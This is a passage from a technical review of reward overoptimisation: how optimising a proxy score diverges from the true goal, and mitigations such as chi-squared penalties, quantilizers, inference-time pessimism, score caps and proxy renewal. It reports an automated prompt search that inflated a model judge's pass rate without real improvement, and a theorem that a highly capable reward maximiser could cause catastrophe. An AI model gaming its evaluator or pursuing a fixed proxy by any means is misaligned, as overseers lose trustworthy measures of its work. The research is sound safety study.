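| COVID-19 policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

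Without a penalty, training produced policies that did far worse than the base policy in every environment. The chi-squared penalty recovered about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulators but only 11% in the COVID-19 one, where the proxy leaves out political cost. In the tomato grid, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the goal, which therefore can't have been optimal.

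The evidence for language models is weaker, because the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was 0.13, while the standard deviation of the KL runs was 0.27. Results also depended on whether the penalty compared states or actions. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

These figures also use the penalty coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't see. The chi-squared penalties on occupancy did well over a wider range of coefficients, so a developer who had to guess the coefficient would probably still do better with them.

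### Quantilizers

A developer can also limit the damage without knowing anything about the proxy's errors. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016 and among the alternatives to reward maximisation that Skalse and colleagues list, ranks the reference policy's outputs by M and samples at random from the top fraction q. An output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times more likely, and the others get probability zero. For any kind of harm that is never negative, this means

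expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the reference policy

The bound holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful outputs highest.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer samples from the top 1% and can multiply expected harm by at most 100. If the reference policy causes serious harm once in a million outputs, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. If the reference rate is one in 1,000, the limit is one in 10. At a reference rate of 1% or more, the bound doesn't rule out serious harm from every output.

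The three-answer example is in that last range, because C makes up 2% of the reference policy's answers and has the highest proxy score. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 always returns C, for a quality of 0.4. With q = 0.5, it returns A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, for a quality of 0.88. This is slightly higher than the peaks of best-of-n (0.844) and KL-penalised training (0.862).

A limit of one in 10,000 is also too weak for a service that produces a million answers a day, since it would allow 100 serious failures daily. For an agent, the guarantee depends on whether the quantilizer ranks single actions or whole sequences. Applying q = 0.01 separately to each of ten actions could make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times more likely. Ranking whole sequences limits the factor to 100, but the agent must then sample and score complete plans before acting. The reference policy also has to be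 safe, and a few thousand samples are too few to confirm a one-in-a-million rate of harm.

Like the quantilizer, best-of-100 can multiply an output's probability by at most 100. The quantilizer's output averages the 99.5th percentile of proxy scores, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

### Pessimism when choosing among samples

Best-of-n has a single setting, n, which determines both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy. Huang and colleagues prove that this is a disadvantage. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and let C be the *coverage* of a better policy, which is low when the reference policy already produces that policy's answers fairly often. For instance, if good answers make up one sixteenth of the reference policy's output, a policy that gives only good answers has C = 16.

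No method can guarantee a shortfall from the better policy's true reward smaller than about ¼√(C · ε²), which is 0.05 when C = 16 and the typical error ε is 0.05. For best-of-n, the upper bound on the shortfall has two terms. One shrinks like C/n, because good answers become more likely to turn up as n grows, and the other grows like √n · ε, because selection picks out errors. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when errors are small.

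Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, samples approximately from the optimum under the chi-squared penalty, without any training:

1. Draw a batch of answers and score each with the proxy.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max{0, (M − λ)/β} over the batch is 1.
3. Draw new answers and accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, (M − λ)/β}.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one last draw if the method accepts none.

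Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.2. Then λ = 0.4. In the second batch, the method always accepts an answer scoring 1.0, accepts one scoring 0.6 a third of the time, and rejects those scoring 0.4 or less. A smaller β gives the proxy more weight. At β = 0.1, λ rises to 0.6 and the method can accept only answers scoring above 0.6.

When β is fixed, drawing more samples brings the output closer to the intended distribution without weakening the guarantee. With the right β, the method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. True performance can still fall with more samples, but not below the guaranteed level. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-penalised optimum can miss this guarantee whatever the value of β.

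They tested the method on GSM8K, the school-mathematics benchmark, with an OpenAssistant reward model and several language models. Under best-of-n, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score stayed high. Under pessimism, accuracy didn't fall, and the proxy score stopped rising at a level set by β. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n can sometimes do as well, so the main benefit of pessimism is that more computation no longer lowers accuracy. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know, so they still have to tune β against an independent measure of quality.

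Ensembles build similar caution into the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this with a single reward model. After ordinary training, the reward model is fine-tuned to give low scores to answers that were selected because they scored highly, while still fitting the human comparisons. An answer then keeps its high score only if lowering it would contradict those comparisons.

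### Capping the proxy score

Another approach is to stop treating a higher proxy score as better once it reaches a certain level. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for rewards with several components, such as separate scores for different aspects of an answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes a version with a single reward model:

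1. Train policies on the reward model without a KL penalty and score them with a gold model throughout.
2. Record the proxy score at which the gold score peaks, called the *proxy point*.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the most cautious proxy point.
4. Train the final policy to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

The last step uses *Lagrangian relaxation*, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight increases while the policy violates the constraint and decreases when it doesn't, so nobody has to guess a fixed weight.

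This method needs enough measurements of the goal to find the peak, and the peak depends on the optimiser. In the three-answer example, quality peaks at a proxy score of 0.613 under best-of-n and 0.619 under the KL penalty (our arithmetic). Raising the best-of-n score to 0.619 would take six draws instead of four. A cap measured with one optimiser may be wrong for another. If the proxy has several components, the right cap on one may also depend on the levels of the others, since a longer answer may be better only if it is also more accurate.

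### Renewing the proxy

New data can extend the reliable range, whereas the methods above only keep the optimiser inside it. The optimised policy is a good source of this data because it more often produces answers that the proxy misjudges. In the three-answer example, C appears on average twice in 100 answers from the reference policy and 28 times in 100 answers chosen by best-of-16. If the raters' new judgements move C below A in the proxy's ranking, best-of-n becomes safe at any n, and quality approaches 0.9 as n grows.

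In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, repeated rounds of feedback prevented a collapse in gold reward but left some overoptimisation, so new data doesn't replace the penalty.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a limited form of safety for a proxy corrected with feedback. It applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the one that maximises the corrected proxy. The corrected proxy and the goal never rank these two in opposite orders, so if the optimised policy scores higher on the corrected proxy, it is at least as good on the goal. The guarantee doesn't cover intermediate policies, so stopping training early could produce a policy that is worse on the goal than either of these two.

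Developers can also use old preference data more carefully. Wang and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the current policy. Another method they describe, DR-PO, restarts training episodes from situations in the original data. These methods keep the policy near outputs that people have judged, but they don't show how people would judge kinds of output that nobody has rated.

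### Errors close to the starting point

Most of these restrictions assume that the proxy is reliable near the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how they fail when it isn't, using an example with five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
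| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi compared best-of-n, a KL-penalised optimum and a much narrower search that adjusts only one number. The narrow search can shift a limited amount of probability towards either end of the list of outputs. It is a rough stand-in for editing a prompt.

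The narrow limits helped with proxy A. Best-of-n first raised the true reward from 0.309 to 0.680, then lowered it towards 0.100 as its selections converged on output e. The narrow search couldn't concentrate on e, and its highest proxy score corresponded to a true reward of 0.603.

With proxy B, the narrow search raised the proxy from 0.751 to 0.870 and lowered the true reward from 0.309 to 0.042. The resulting policy produces output a 92% of the time and is 0.44 nats from the starting policy, about as far as best-of-3 (our arithmetic). A limit on distance gives little protection here because the policy only has to produce its most common output more often.

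Wahi calculated these results exactly from made-up numbers, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Over the starting distribution, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and proxy B has one of −0.43 (our arithmetic). Proxy B therefore isn't a correlated proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, and a simple check against trustworthy ratings of a modest sample of ordinary outputs would have caught this failure.

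Real systems can have errors close to the start too. Wahi describes an automated search that revised a model's prompt without changing its weights. One revision used vocabulary that the model judge scored highly, and the pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Limiting the length of the edit would have helped little, because a single line can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Wahi therefore advises measuring changes in behaviour as well as in the text.

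### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Penalties and caps reduce what a capable optimiser can achieve. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this loss is unavoidable when a sufficiently capable agent has an objective that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. Such an objective is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also leaves the agent free to use any means.

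Marklund and colleagues compare a robot controlled by an untrained network with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second would reshape the world to increase that reward, probably with terrible results. They set a safety threshold between the true rewards of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

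Their main theorem bounds how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold on average:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the average true reward from maximising the best reward function chosen without any information, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. The quantity p measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, the highest probability with which an agent that knew its environment could bring it about is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these averages.

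The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a thousand, the proxy has to identify roughly a thousand safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one of them.

With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 billion comparisons. If p is one in a hundred, the minimum is only 233 bits (our arithmetic). How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on p, which nobody has measured.

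Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive for a coding agent that manages an energy grid. An outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and the proxy would need a list of millions or billions of such outcomes. But the theorem's requirement depends on how many bits are needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than are needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 20 bits.

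The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. In practice, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them, and a reward model can learn that from a few examples. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes, with equal rewards within a group and independent rewards between groups. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

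Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely changes p, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the grid stays on and nobody tampers with it" may be attainable almost everywhere. Since the bound uses the most attainable group, a single group with p = 0.5 would reduce the bound to about five bits. The remaining questions would then be whether preferences divide into such broad groups, and whether a reward model would place the boundaries correctly in situations that nobody has rated.

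The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. This is doubtful too, because people build grids, laws and software partly to make acceptable outcomes easy to reach. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent maximises the proxy exactly and has full knowledge of its environment. Today's systems are usually trained for a limited time and then deployed with fixed weights, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems behave like that agent.

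Their other main result is more encouraging. It concerns an agent that maximises the proxy with a KL penalty, which keeps it close to the best policies available without any information. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing at most that amount, and a strength of optimisation, with which the agent does better on average than those policies. The only condition is that the policies, which look equally good in advance, sometimes turn out to differ in quality. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right strength.

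The result about catastrophe also requires the designer to fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the designer can correct it after seeing what it does, the agent needs far less information at the start, because the designer only has to judge the outcomes that the agent becomes able to reach. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without limiting capability, but they haven't proved when it would work.
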